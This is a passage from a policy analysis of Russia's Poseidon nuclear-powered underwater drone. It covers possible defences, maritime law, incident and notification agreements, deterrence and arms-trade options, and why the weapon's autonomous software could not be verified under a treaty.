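The last column overstates the time available to defenders, because they are unlikely to detect the slow vehicle at 100 nautical miles. If flow noise were the only sound and it spread evenly in all directions, the same sensor would detect the vehicle at about 8 nautical miles. At 30 knots, the vehicle would cover that distance in 16 minutes, so a slow approach can give defenders less time than a fast one.

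A torpedo would also run out of fuel before covering 44 nautical miles at that speed, so an aircraft would have to carry it most of the way. A P-8 can fly 100 nautical miles in about a quarter of an hour and drop a torpedo ahead of the vehicle. The torpedo must dive deep enough to reach the vehicle, and Sutton thinks Poseidon's combination of speed and depth will require new torpedoes. Depth would be less of a problem in the shallow water near New York.

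Sutton would prefer to put the weapons on the seabed beforehand. Aircraft would lay a network of sensors and torpedo-armed mines across Poseidon's likely path. If a mine's torpedo had a range of 5 nautical miles at 55 knots, the mine would have to fire when the vehicle was about 8 nautical miles away, and it could cover 5 nautical miles on either side. A single line across the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Scotland would need more than 50 such mines. The gaps suit a barrier because the underwater ridge there has no passage deeper than about 850 metres, so Poseidon could not cross at its claimed maximum depth. The Pacific has no equivalent natural barrier between Kamchatka and California.

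Sutton also suggests a hypersonic missile that releases a small torpedo or a nuclear depth charge. At five times the speed of sound, the missile would cover 500 nautical miles in about ten minutes, while Poseidon would travel only 12 nautical miles. A nuclear depth charge would not need to hit Poseidon, but using one would mean crossing the nuclear threshold to prevent a nuclear attack.

Hitting every vehicle even once would be hard. If each shot had an even chance of success (an invented figure), a 95 percent chance of stopping all six of Khabarovsk's weapons would require seven shots at each, or 42 in total. The chance that a hit would cause a nuclear explosion is also unknown. Designers try to prevent damage to a warhead from setting off a nuclear explosion, but Russia could have added a fuze that fires if the vehicle comes under attack.

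### Defences in service and on order

The main new programme in the North Atlantic is meant to find submarines and includes no announced weapon for stopping Poseidon. On 10 November 2026 Britain announced an initial £90 million for Atlantic Net, a network of sensors and uncrewed vehicles that the company Ocean Infinity Solutions will help provide. It will give warships and attack submarines earlier warning of Russian submarines, according to the Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026). Allison (2026) reports in *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months* that the network should start work in 2027, two years after Britain conceived it. Britain will share what it learns with NATO and with the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European countries. Later phases would add drone ships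 and underwater vehicles owned by the Royal Navy.

Ships cost far more than sensors. Britain and Norway plan a joint fleet of at least 13 Type 26 anti-submarine frigates, and Norway's share of at least five is part of a £10 billion deal, according to a UK government press release. Neither sum is the price of a defence against Poseidon, because the frigates and sensors would be useful against any Russian submarine and an American coastal barrier with its own interceptors would be a separate expense.

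Analysts disagree about whether Poseidon can be stopped. Modern Diplomacy's *Poseidon Torpedo* (2025) states that no viable defence exists, and Vesti reported that Leonkov made the same claim to Russian media. Clark thought the United States could hear the weapon but had not deployed anything good enough to stop it. A crewed submarine may turn away when it hears sonar or a near miss, whereas Poseidon "would just keep going until physically stopped". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist interviewed for the same article, thought defences were possible and should be easier to build than missile defences, though he was unsure how well they would work. Lewis and Clark are more convincing because a noisy vehicle that takes two days to arrive gives defenders many chances to try to stop it.

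Sutton sees a stronger case for buying such a defence for fleets than for cities. He argues that the threat of retaliation already deters an attack on a city, but might not deter one at sea. A direct defence of cities could even do harm, he argues, as American missile defence may have done. Fleets can also gain time by sailing away. A vehicle 100 nautical miles behind a carrier group would take 150 minutes to catch it if the group was moving away at 30 knots, compared with 86 minutes if it stayed still.

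Spending on better sensors seems wiser than building a barrier around American ports. The barrier would have to work almost perfectly against a few Poseidons, while hundreds of Russian missiles could still reach the same port cities. Better sensors are worth buying anyway because they also help protect undersea cables and find ordinary submarines. New torpedoes that can reach Poseidon would be worth developing to defend fleets if Russia showed that Poseidon could find moving ships.

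### What a navy may do with one in peacetime

It is unclear under the law of the sea whether an unmanned naval vehicle is a warship. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly as a ship under a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew". A warship on the high seas is immune from interference by other states. Some governments and lawyers think a remote crew is enough, or that a state's naval drones have immunity as government ships. Others think the crew must be on board. Russia's Poseidon could count as a weapon instead of a ship, but it would still be Russian property, and no rule plainly gives another navy the right to take it.

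In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized a small American research drone off the Philippines, near the ship that had launched it. The Pentagon said the drone had sovereign immunity. China said it had picked up an unidentified object that might endanger shipping, and returned it five days later. The drone was unarmed and cheap, and both governments would have treated the incident more seriously if it had involved a nuclear weapon.

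The rules are stricter within 12 nautical miles of a coast, where submarines and "other underwater vehicles" must travel on the surface and show their flag to have the right of innocent passage. A submerged Poseidon there would be breaking the law, and the United States could demand that it leave. But the vehicle might not be able to receive the demand, and at 70 knots it would cross those 12 miles in about ten minutes.

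A navy that finds a slow or stationary vehicle may not know whether it is nuclear. Poseidon is at least 20 metres long, which distinguishes it from most survey drones, but the US Navy's Orca, a large underwater drone, is about 26 metres long with its payload section. Roughly ten centimetres of water halves the strength of typical gamma rays, so there is essentially no radiation to detect from ten metres away. Even a diver who confirmed that the vehicle had a reactor could not be sure that it carried a warhead, because Russia might be testing it without one.

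Suppose the US Navy finds a Poseidon lying 60 nautical miles off Virginia. The Navy could leave the weapon there and watch it, but any president would find that hard to defend in public. It could try to raise the weapon, but that might set off an anti-tampering device. It could also destroy the weapon, but Russia might then say that the vehicle had strayed because of a fault and that the United States had attacked its nuclear forces. Russian doctrine allows nuclear use in response to an attack on military sites if the attack would undermine Russia's ability to retaliate. Losing one Poseidon would not do that, but Russian officers might fear that the Americans were hunting the others.

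The best response is probably to watch the vehicle closely, tell Moscow at once and use force only if it starts moving towards the coast. Watching would be much safer if the two governments had already agreed what should happen next.

### Agreements on incidents, tests and lost vehicles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972, after years of their ships harassing and sometimes hitting one another. Ships must keep far enough apart to avoid collisions and may not simulate attacks by aiming weapons. Each side also broadcasts warnings of dangerous activities on the high seas, usually three to five days in advance. Naval officers meet regularly to discuss complaints, which keeps most complaints from reaching politicians. Britain made a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and Norway did so in 1990.

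The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement does not fit Poseidon well. It defines a warship as having a crew, and its rules about signals and safe distances assume that someone is on watch. The two governments have widened the agreement before, with a 1973 protocol that extended some protection to civilian ships. They could add uncrewed vehicles by requiring each navy to name an officer responsible for every large one it sends to sea, and to keep armed ones a set distance from the other's coast. A navy that found a Poseidon breaking these rules could cite a clear violation and contact the responsible officer, though the rules would not help it find one.

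Advance notice of tests would be easier to agree on. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Poseidon tests require no such notice. Russia already closes parts of the Barents Sea and warns ships to stay away, but it doesn't explain what is under way. It could add the date, the area and that a reactor-powered vehicle would be running, without giving the vehicle's speed or depth. In *Focus 2026* (2026), the Norwegian Intelligence Service expects Russia to go on testing advanced weapons near Norway, so this notice would be useful whether or not Poseidon ever goes on patrol.

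A lost vehicle is the most urgent case, and an older agreement partly covers it. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a "possible detonation" of a nuclear weapon that could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner must also try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Russia could argue that a missing Poseidon with a locked warhead could not detonate, so the two governments should agree that any loss of contact beyond a set time counts. The procedure might run as follows:

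1. The owner reports the vehicle's last known position, course and speed, and says whether it carries a warhead.
2. Other navies search for it and share what they find, but do not touch it.
3. The owner gets the first chance to recover it, with foreign ships watching.
4. If it heads for a coast and does not respond, the threatened country may destroy it, and the owner agrees in advance not to treat this as an attack.

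A fast response matters most in the first step, detection. A vehicle moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 180 nautical miles of its starting point after six hours, an area about the size of Germany. After 24 hours the area is 16 times as large.

Norway would be well placed to take the first call. Nordmo (2026) reports in *Norsk direktelinje til russisk kommandør* ("Norwegian direct line to Russian commander") that Norway's operational headquarters has a direct line to the commander of Russia's Northern Fleet. Nordmo adds that Russia benefits from low tension in the north but weighs this against its wish to deter NATO. Norway would still have to pass the information to Washington quickly, and the Pacific would need another line.

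Russia has not always been quick to accept foreign help after a submarine accident. When the Kursk sank in the Barents Sea in August 2000, Russia waited two days to tell the public and four to accept British and Norwegian help. All 118 men aboard died. In 2005, however, it asked for help about a day after a small submarine became trapped off Kamchatka, and a British underwater robot freed it with all seven men alive. An unmanned weapon has no crew to save, so Russia would lose its strongest reason to ask for help. But Russia would not want another country to find the weapon first. Clark doubted that Russia would willingly put a nuclear weapon where someone could steal it.

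These arrangements would reduce the danger from accidents but not from a deliberate attack. A government planning an attack could even report a weapon as lost to delay the response, so the threatened country needs the right to destroy the weapon.

### The danger to Russia's missile submarines

A search for Poseidon carriers can also find the submarines Russia relies on for retaliation. The Kola Peninsula has some two-thirds of Russia's second-strike capability, according to The Star's *Norway's security service sees stepped-up Russian espionage in Arctic* (2026). FPRI's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) describes how Russia's missile submarines patrol partly in the Arctic, where the Northern Fleet protects them in what analysts call a bastion. An allied submarine that enters the bastion to trail Khabarovsk's sister boat will look to Russia like one preparing to sink its missile submarines.

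Russia has some reason to worry that its submarines could be tracked. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the Substack writer pimpale, states that the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. That may be too strong, but it could affect Russian planning even if it is only partly true. Baker warns that tracking could create "use it or lose it" pressure, and that officers could mistake a drone's odd behaviour for the start of an attack. Better tracking could also give Russia more reason to want Poseidon.

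Russia's ambassador in Oslo, Nikolai Korchunov, has called the flights from Norway a deliberate attempt to raise military tension, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterk russisk reaksjon på flytokt til Kolahalvøya fra norske baser* ("Strong Russian reaction to flights to the Kola Peninsula from Norwegian bases"). Norwegian authorities say the missions will remain controlled and predictable, High North News reports. The Norwegian Intelligence Service sees a growing risk of unintended incidents, partly because some Russian units are poorly trained.

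Allies can lower this risk by choosing where they search. Russian missile submarines can hit the United States from the Barents Sea without crossing the ridge between Greenland and Scotland, but Poseidon has to cross it to reach New York. Sensors along the ridge and near American ports would detect Poseidon while leaving most of the missile submarines untracked. The allies would give up their best chance of destroying all the weapons at once, aboard the carrier, though they could not use that chance in peacetime anyway.

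## Deterring, matching or bargaining with the state that builds one

The United States does not need a new nuclear weapon to answer Poseidon, because its existing forces could retaliate for an attack and a new weapon would not recover a vehicle that Russia had lost. Its best course is probably to say plainly that it will hold Russia responsible for any Poseidon explosion, and to seek limits on the weapon as part of a wider treaty. In return, Russia most wants a limit on missile defence, which has become much harder for the United States to concede.

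| Response | How it would work | Main cost | Likely Russian reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | Existing missiles and submarines would retaliate for an attack | No new spending, but the risk of accidents remains | Deploy Poseidon and publicise it |
| Announce how the United States would answer | Removes doubt about unclear cases, such as an explosion at sea | Lost credibility if a president does not follow through | Threats in return, with little change to its plans |
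| Add other nuclear forces | Gives a president more ways to answer a limited attack | Roughly $10 billion for a new sea-launched cruise missile | Add warheads of its own |
| Build a matching weapon | Threatens Russian ports, or gives Washington something to trade | A new vehicle, reactor and carrier, and more accidents | Keep Poseidon and cite the American weapon as the reason |
| Impose political or economic costs | Slows the programme or embarrasses Russia | Less chance of talks | Find other suppliers and refuse to negotiate |
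| Offer a trade | Russia limits or scraps Poseidon in return for a concession | Probably limits on missile defence | Ask for more, especially on interceptors in space |

### The Atlantic Council's advice

The fullest set of recommendations comes from Kroenig, Massa and Trotti (2020), in *Russia's Exotic Nuclear Weapons and Implications for the United States and NATO*. It draws on a workshop that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The experts there remained puzzled about why Putin wanted nuclear-powered weapons at all. Most thought that he really feared for Russia's deterrent and wanted Russia to look like a great power. Because nobody could be sure, the report matched its advice to several possible motives:

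- If Russia fears a disarming attack, the United States can reassure it, for example with technical briefings on how little American missile defences could do against a Russian strike.
- If Putin wants attention, Western governments can ignore the weapons or make fun of them, and let Russia waste its money.
- If Russia is looking for an advantage outside New START, Washington can insist on discussing the new weapons before extending the treaty.
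- If Russia wants to intimidate NATO or fight a limited nuclear war, the allies can add low-yield warheads, regional missile defences and hypersonic missiles, and look for ways to attack Poseidon.

The report also recommended that American intelligence agencies make understanding Russia's motives a priority, which was sensible because much of the other advice depends on what those motives are.

Some of these measures work against each other. More missile defences in Europe would make it harder to reassure Russia, and a government that had dismissed Poseidon as useless would struggle to justify paying Russia to scrap it. Kroenig and colleagues acknowledge that mocking the weapon might also provoke Putin into building something more dangerous. Washington gave up the leverage it had from New START in 2021, when it extended the treaty for five years without getting any limit on Poseidon.

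### Why Poseidon may change little

The case for doing nothing new is that Russia could destroy American cities long before it had Poseidon. Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of Russia's estimated 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, which is better than any planner could count on. About 180 would survive. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. Even if each one destroyed a separate warhead, about 136 would still arrive.

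The table shows what six Poseidons would add if one loaded carrier submarine survived and all six reached their targets. The last two defences in it are hypothetical.

| American missile defence | Missile warheads that arrive | Increase from six Poseidons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 180 | 3% |
| 44 interceptors, each with one hit | 136 | 4% |
| A defence that stops 90% | 18 | 33% |
| A defence that stops 99% | About 2 | About 330% |

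If 136 warheads did not deter a president, 142 would be unlikely to do so. Poseidon would matter only if American defences became almost perfect. It also cannot prevent retaliation by American missile submarines, each of which carries about 90 warheads.

Kroenig and colleagues ask why Russia didn't build more ordinary missiles if it feared for its deterrent. Part of their answer is that New START didn't limit Poseidon, but that reason disappeared when the treaty expired. Russia can now put more warheads on missiles it already has, which is surely cheaper than building submarines for Poseidon.

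The argument that little has changed is convincing for a deliberate attack on a city. It is weaker for an attack on a fleet, which Sutton thought harder to deter. It does not apply to accidents, because the threat of retaliation cannot prevent a navigation fault.

### Announcing the response

The United States could deal with some of these unclear cases by announcing in advance that it will hold Russia responsible for any nuclear explosion caused by a Poseidon, even if it happens at sea or Moscow calls it a malfunction. Russia would then have less reason to hope that it could sink a fleet and blame a software error.

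The announcement should not promise nuclear retaliation. After an accident, a president who had promised it would have to either start a nuclear war or back down in public. It would be better to say that Washington would take any prompt warning of a lost vehicle into account, which would give Russia a reason to report the loss.

In *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, Kroenig and Rosenstein want the United States to keep some ambiguity about when it would use nuclear weapons, so that an enemy has to assume it might. A statement on Poseidon fits this advice if it leaves the form of the response open.

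A statement also has an advantage over a military signal. Peters and Glickman (2025), in *Forward Deployment of Non-Strategic Nuclear Weapons Is Needed to Deter Adversary Aggression*, point out that China and North Korea cannot tell whether an alert of American bombers is aimed at them or at Russia, and doubt that either country would believe American assurances in a crisis. Washington could avoid this problem by making its statement about Poseidon in peacetime and leaving its bombers where they are.

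Russia would probably respond with threats. In July 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, said that Poseidon was the best way to make life in Britain as hard as possible, Vesti reported. The same article cited a Daily Express story as a sign that the West had taken Putin's words about the weapon as a warning. An alarmed American statement would produce more such headlines, so a dry one would be better.

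### More nuclear weapons, or a matching one

Kroenig and Rosenstein recommend putting more warheads on existing American missiles, which could take weeks to years depending on the missile. They also treat the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile as the minimum addition to American regional forces. The Biden administration tried to cancel this missile, but Congress kept funding it. An early Congressional Budget Office estimate put its cost at about $10 billion over a decade.

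The cruise missile would give a president another way to answer a nuclear attack on a fleet without using a weapon based in the United States. But Peters and Glickman, who support the missile, don't expect it before 2034, several years after Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to be on duty. The US Navy also already has a low-yield warhead on some submarine missiles for a limited response. Poseidon therefore adds little to the case for the cruise missile, though the missile may have other uses against Russia or China.

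The Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon* (2025) argues that such weapons could make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. It favours relying on submarines for a secure second strike, and notes that the United States already plans to spend $1.7 trillion over 30 years to modernise its nuclear forces. More American warheads could also strengthen the fear that seems to have led Russia to develop Poseidon, particularly if Washington aimed them at Russian nuclear forces, as Kroenig and Rosenstein advise.

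Building an American Poseidon would be the worst of these options. Moscow is hundreds of miles from the sea, and ships can reach St Petersburg only through narrow, shallow waters. New York, Los Angeles and many other large American cities are on or near the open ocean. An American version would therefore threaten less than the Russian one, and American missiles can already reach every target it could. Kroenig and colleagues, who favour a stronger deterrent, also reject copying Russia's weapons.

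The United States began developing a similar weapon in 1957, a nuclear-powered cruise missile known as Project Pluto. It ran a full-scale engine on the ground in Nevada in May 1964 but cancelled the project that July. Ballistic missiles could do the same job by then, and officials worried that the Soviet Union would respond by building a nuclear-powered missile of its own.

### Sanctions and embarrassment

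Sanctions have probably lost most of their power over Russia's Poseidon programme. In April 2022 the United States sanctioned United Shipbuilding Corporation, the state company that includes the shipyard and design bureau behind Poseidon. The yard launched the submarine Khabarovsk three and a half years later. Western governments can still pursue firms that smuggle electronics to Russia, but this is more likely to delay later submarines than to end the programme.

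New sanctions would also make a trade less likely. In September 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister for arms control, said that the prospects for strategic talks depended on whether Washington really improved relations. He complained of American efforts to push Russia out of energy markets, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. Washington might therefore have to offer sanctions relief as part of a deal, although European governments would object if it did so while the war in Ukraine continued.

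A less expensive option is publicity. Norway and other Arctic countries could keep publicly asking Russia what would happen to Poseidon's reactor if a test failed. Russia would probably deny any danger, but it might agree to give notice of tests to quiet the complaints.

### What Washington did after the October 2025 tests

American officials did not present their main nuclear decision after the tests as a response to Poseidon. Trump's first reaction, which was to the Burevestnik flight, was close to the policy of changing nothing. He said Putin should end the war in Ukraine instead of testing missiles, and that the United States had a nuclear submarine right off Russia's shore.

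On 29 October, the day Putin announced the Poseidon test, Trump posted that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He named no particular test, but in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks*, Moniz thought the order seemed to be a response to Russia's new delivery systems, since neither Russia nor China had held explosive nuclear tests since the 1990s. The Kremlin stressed that neither of its tests had been nuclear, according to Dawn's *Trump tells Pentagon to immediately resume testing US nuclear weapons*.

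Trump and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, explained Trump's order to start nuclear testing differently. Wright said the tests would involve "noncritical explosions", which check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*), but Trump told CBS that Russia and China were testing in secret. In mid-December it was still unclear what change in policy, if any, would follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

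Since 1992, American law has banned nuclear tests unless a foreign state conducts one. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a pending defence bill would authorise new underground tests, but the wording it quoted repeats this existing provision.

Thomas DiNanno gave the clearest explanation on 6 February 2026, in his *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (2026). He said that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield, and accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020. He mentioned Poseidon separately, as a reason for a new treaty covering all Russian nuclear weapons. He spoke three months after the order, so his explanation may not describe what Trump had in mind in October, but it does fit what Trump told CBS.

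The evidence for the Chinese test is disputed. An American official later said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 and that an explosion was almost the only possible cause. According to the Hoover Institution, the head of the organisation that runs the station replied that the signals were too small to identify from its data alone.

Wright said in May 2026 that the United States did not need explosive tests, though he accepted that the president could order them (Salem, 2026). By August another official was citing the suspected Chinese tests as a reason to prepare for American ones (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, used chemical explosives to set off a large underground explosion in Nevada. It aimed to get better at detecting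 small nuclear tests, especially the hidden ones that Washington suspects China of holding, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

A US nuclear explosive test would have been a poor response to Poseidon, because Russia had tested a reactor and a vehicle, not a warhead. The United States also regularly tests its own delivery vehicles, and it launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile on 5 November 2025.

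Renewed testing would also help America's rivals more than the United States. The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian ones and 45 Chinese ones. If each country held ten more tests, the American total would grow by 1 percent and the Chinese total by 22 percent. Putin has said Russia would respond in kind to an American test.

### Trading Poseidon for limits on missile defence

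One of Russia's main demands is an assurance that American defences will never be able to stop its retaliation. When Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year, he warned that American interceptors in space could undo the offer. Poseidon is only a small part of what the United States wants to limit, which also includes Burevestnik, Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

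The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty offers a starting point. As amended in 1974, it allowed each country 100 interceptors at a single site. The United States withdrew in 2002. A new limit of 100 long-range interceptors would let it keep its present 44 and add 56 more. If all 100 hit separate warheads in the first-strike example, about 80 warheads would still arrive. If the limit also covered interceptors on ships and in space, Russia would hardly need Poseidon as insurance.

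Before 2025 the United States could have accepted this limit without giving up much militarily, because official policy was to defend the country against North Korea and Iran, not Russia. In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a shield, including interceptors in space, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Kroenig and Rosenstein call the plan, now known as Golden Dome, a major departure from earlier policy. It also makes the Atlantic Council's 2020 advice to reassure Russia harder to follow, because American officials can no longer say they are not trying to stop a Russian attack.

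Golden Dome therefore makes a trade harder for both sides. Russia has more reason to keep Poseidon, which space-based interceptors cannot hit. The United States would have to give up a central part of a programme that Trump said would cost $175 billion, rather than a few interceptors it had no plans to build.

| Possible trade | What Russia gives up | What the United States gives up | Main obstacle |
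| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Poseidon patrols in peacetime | Secrecy about the number and location of its interceptors | Russia gets no limit on defences |
| Delay | Poseidons beyond an agreed number | Interceptors in space for ten years | Trump wants Golden Dome working within a few years |
| A full exchange | Poseidon and Burevestnik | Interceptors in space, and more than 100 elsewhere | The United States gives up Golden Dome's main purpose |

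The ten-year delay looks the most promising, because the interceptors may not be useful against Russia within ten years anyway. They circle the earth, so only a few are near any launch site at any moment. In 2025 an American Physical Society panel estimated that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together might take about 16,000 interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to stop one or two missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. A delay would save the United States some of that money, though supporters of the programme would call it a surrender.

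History suggests that a deal might also be possible without limits on missile defence. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if Ronald Reagan confined his planned missile shield to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Four months later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and in December 1987 the two men signed a treaty eliminating the ground-based ones. But Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and his country's economy was in trouble. Ryabkov said on 20 October 2026 that he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks, RIA Novosti reported.

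### Does paying encourage more bargaining chips?

Rewarding Russia for giving up Poseidon might encourage it or another state to build a new weapon just to trade it away. Kroenig and colleagues list bargaining as one of Russia's possible motives for building Poseidon. Russia wanted to extend New START at the time, and it may have hoped that Poseidon would frighten Washington into agreeing, or that it could give up Poseidon instead of its shorter-range weapons.

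Whether a payment encourages more weapons depends on what the builder would do without it. Let c be the cost of the weapon, w its value to the builder if it keeps it, v the value of the concession, and q the chance of a trade. Building the weapon pays if

qv + (1 − q)w > c.

If the weapon is worth more to the state than it costs to build, the state would build it anyway, so the prospect of a concession for giving it up is not the cause. If the weapon is worth less than it costs, the hope of a concession can make it worth building. Suppose the weapon costs 10 to build and is worth 6 to the state, and the concession is worth 18. The state then expects to gain by building if it thinks the chance of a trade is better than one in three.

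Russia does not appear to have started developing Poseidon as a bargaining chip. Early design work began around 1990, when the treaty limiting missile defences was still in force. Putin's public announcement of the weapon in 2018 fits that motive better, but Russia then got its extension of New START without giving Poseidon up. Russia may still be willing to trade it away, even if it did not build it for that purpose.

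Weapons meant as bargaining chips can be hard to give up. In the early 1970s Henry Kissinger supported long-range cruise missiles partly as something to trade in arms talks, but the Pentagon later refused to trade them away. The American missiles sent to Europe in 1983 were more useful in bargaining. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. That bargain worked partly because Soviet leaders greatly feared the American missiles, but Russia would have little reason to fear an American copy of Poseidon.

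Washington could reduce the danger by offering concessions that also benefit the United States, such as delaying space-based interceptors. It could also insist on a rule covering all similar weapons, so that Russia could not trade away Poseidon and then start work on a replacement. The concessions should take effect only as Russia dismantles vehicles or accepts limits on them, because Russia could easily restart a project it had merely cancelled.

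### If the builder were China or North Korea

American missile defences matter more to a country with a smaller arsenal. China has about 600 warheads. If it lost 90 percent of them in a first strike, 60 would remain, and America's 44 interceptors would leave 16 if they never missed. Six unmanned submarines would then add 38 percent to the number getting through, compared with 4 percent for Russia. The comparison is crude, because some Chinese warheads cannot reach the United States and real interceptors miss, but it suggests that China has a better reason than Russia to want such a weapon.

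China could also keep building missiles, which would be cheaper. DiNanno expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. An unmanned submarine traveling at 30 knots would take more than a week to cover the roughly 5,700 nautical miles from Shanghai to Los Angeles. It would be more useful in a war over Taiwan, against Guam or the Japanese ports the US Navy depends on. The American announcement should therefore cover attacks on allies and overseas bases, and Washington should agree on it with Japan first.

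A trade with China would be harder to arrange because the two countries have never agreed to a treaty limiting their nuclear forces. The United States could begin with smaller steps, such as the reciprocal visits to nuclear sites it was seeking in October 2026 (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). China might agree not to send unmanned nuclear weapons on patrol if it had not yet invested much in them, and the United States would give up almost nothing by making the same promise.

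Of the states compared here, North Korea would gain the most from an unmanned weapon. If it had about 50 warheads and lost 90 percent of them, American interceptors might stop the remaining five or so. But its Haeil drone is much less capable than Russia's Poseidon. State media said in 2023 that one version had covered 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours, an average of less than 8 knots. At that speed it could threaten South Korean and Japanese ports but not the United States, so the main response should be better harbour defences in those two countries.

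Retaliation is also a more believable threat against North Korea, which could do far less damage to the United States than Russia could. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review already says that Kim Jong Un's government would not survive if it ever used nuclear weapons.

Paying North Korea would carry the greatest risk of encouraging more weapons, because it has traded restraint for aid before. Under a 1994 agreement it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. New UN sanctions are unlikely while Russia protects North Korea. According to DiNanno, Moscow now calls the country's nuclear programme a "closed issue". Any American deal with Russia over Poseidon should therefore forbid Russia to share the drone's reactor or design, since a long-range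 drone could give North Korea a way round American missile defences.

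## Why governments have not agreed, and what could be verified

Russia and the United States could verify a limit on the number of Poseidons with methods they have used for decades, but they have no good way to verify a rule about what the weapon's software may decide. Verification is not the main reason there is no agreement, though. By late November 2026 the two governments had not even begun formal talks on replacing New START.

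### What satellites and inspectors can count

Governments check arms treaties partly through national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that monitor a country from outside its territory. The first US-Soviet limits on offensive missiles, in 1972, relied on these alone. They covered silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count, but not warheads, which satellites could not see.

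| Item | What satellites show | What an inspection could add | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrier submarines | Boats at a pier, but not those under a roof | Number of launch tubes | Where a boat goes after it dives |
| Piers and storage buildings | Location, size and traffic | Contents | Stores that Russia has not declared |
| Test support ships | Departures and returns | Little | What the vehicle did under water |
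| Poseidon vehicles | Only those left in the open | Number and dimensions | Vehicles kept somewhere else |
| Reactors | Nothing | Whether a reactor has run | Its power, unless Russia shares the design |
| Target-selection software | Nothing | Almost nothing | Whether the vehicle may choose its own target |
| Ability to operate without a crew | Nothing reliable | Cockpit and controls | Whether a software update could replace the crew |

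The submarines are the easiest part to count. The Severodvinsk shipyard built Khabarovsk indoors, so satellite images showed little for 11 years, but the boat had to leave the building long before it could go on patrol. Converting an old submarine, as Russia did with Belgorod, would be a better way to cheat because the work could pass for an ordinary refit.

Tests are also hard to hide completely. In November 2022 American officials told CNN that they had seen Belgorod and its support ships sail to an Arctic test area and start back, apparently without testing Poseidon. The vehicles are large enough to recognise in satellite images. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a 24-metre Poseidon would be about 80 pixels long and 7 wide. But a tarpaulin would hide it, so counting vehicles needs inspectors.

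New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped them. Inspectors at a Poseidon base could count the launch tubes and stored vehicles and put a uniquely numbered tag on each vehicle. Any untagged vehicle found at any location would then be a violation. Hypothetically, if Russia declared ten storage buildings and hid an untagged vehicle in one of them, inspectors who opened three buildings at random each year would have a 30 percent chance of finding it in the first year and an 83 percent chance over five years. This method would fail if the vehicle were at a site Russia had not declared.

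Finding out whether a vehicle carries a warhead is harder. In July 1989 American scientists put a gamma-ray detector on a launch tube of the Soviet cruiser Slava and identified uranium and plutonium in the warhead of the missile inside. But once a Poseidon's reactor had run, it would give off strong radiation that could hide the warhead's. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting every vehicle as armed.

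Inspectors could check a promise to keep every Poseidon aboard its carrier submarine in peacetime by putting tamper-evident seals on the launch tubes before a patrol and examining them when the submarine returned. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses underwater seals in ponds of spent reactor fuel, though conditions on the outside of a submarine are much harsher. The seals would not stop Russia from firing the weapons in a war or show where the submarine had been. The inspections would reveal its sailing dates, which Russia might find hard to accept, and inspectors might not discover a violation until two months after it happened.

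### Why inspectors cannot check the software

Suppose Russia promised that a Poseidon could attack only the target that officers had entered before its release. To confirm this, American inspectors would have to:

1. read the vehicle's full source code and understand what it does in every situation
2. confirm that the program installed in the vehicle came from that source code
3. check that every other Poseidon carries the same program
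4. make sure nobody changes it after they leave

Russia would almost certainly refuse the first step, because the code would show how the vehicle navigates and evades pursuit. The other steps would be difficult even if Russia cooperated. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can insert a back door that is not in the source code. Engineers can prove that a given program never takes certain actions, but the proof would not cover a different program that Russia installs the following week.

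Watching demonstrations of the weapon would not settle the matter either, because a Poseidon could pass every one and still have a targeting mode that switched on only in wartime. From 2009 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators missed it for about six years, although they could buy the cars and test them as often as they liked.

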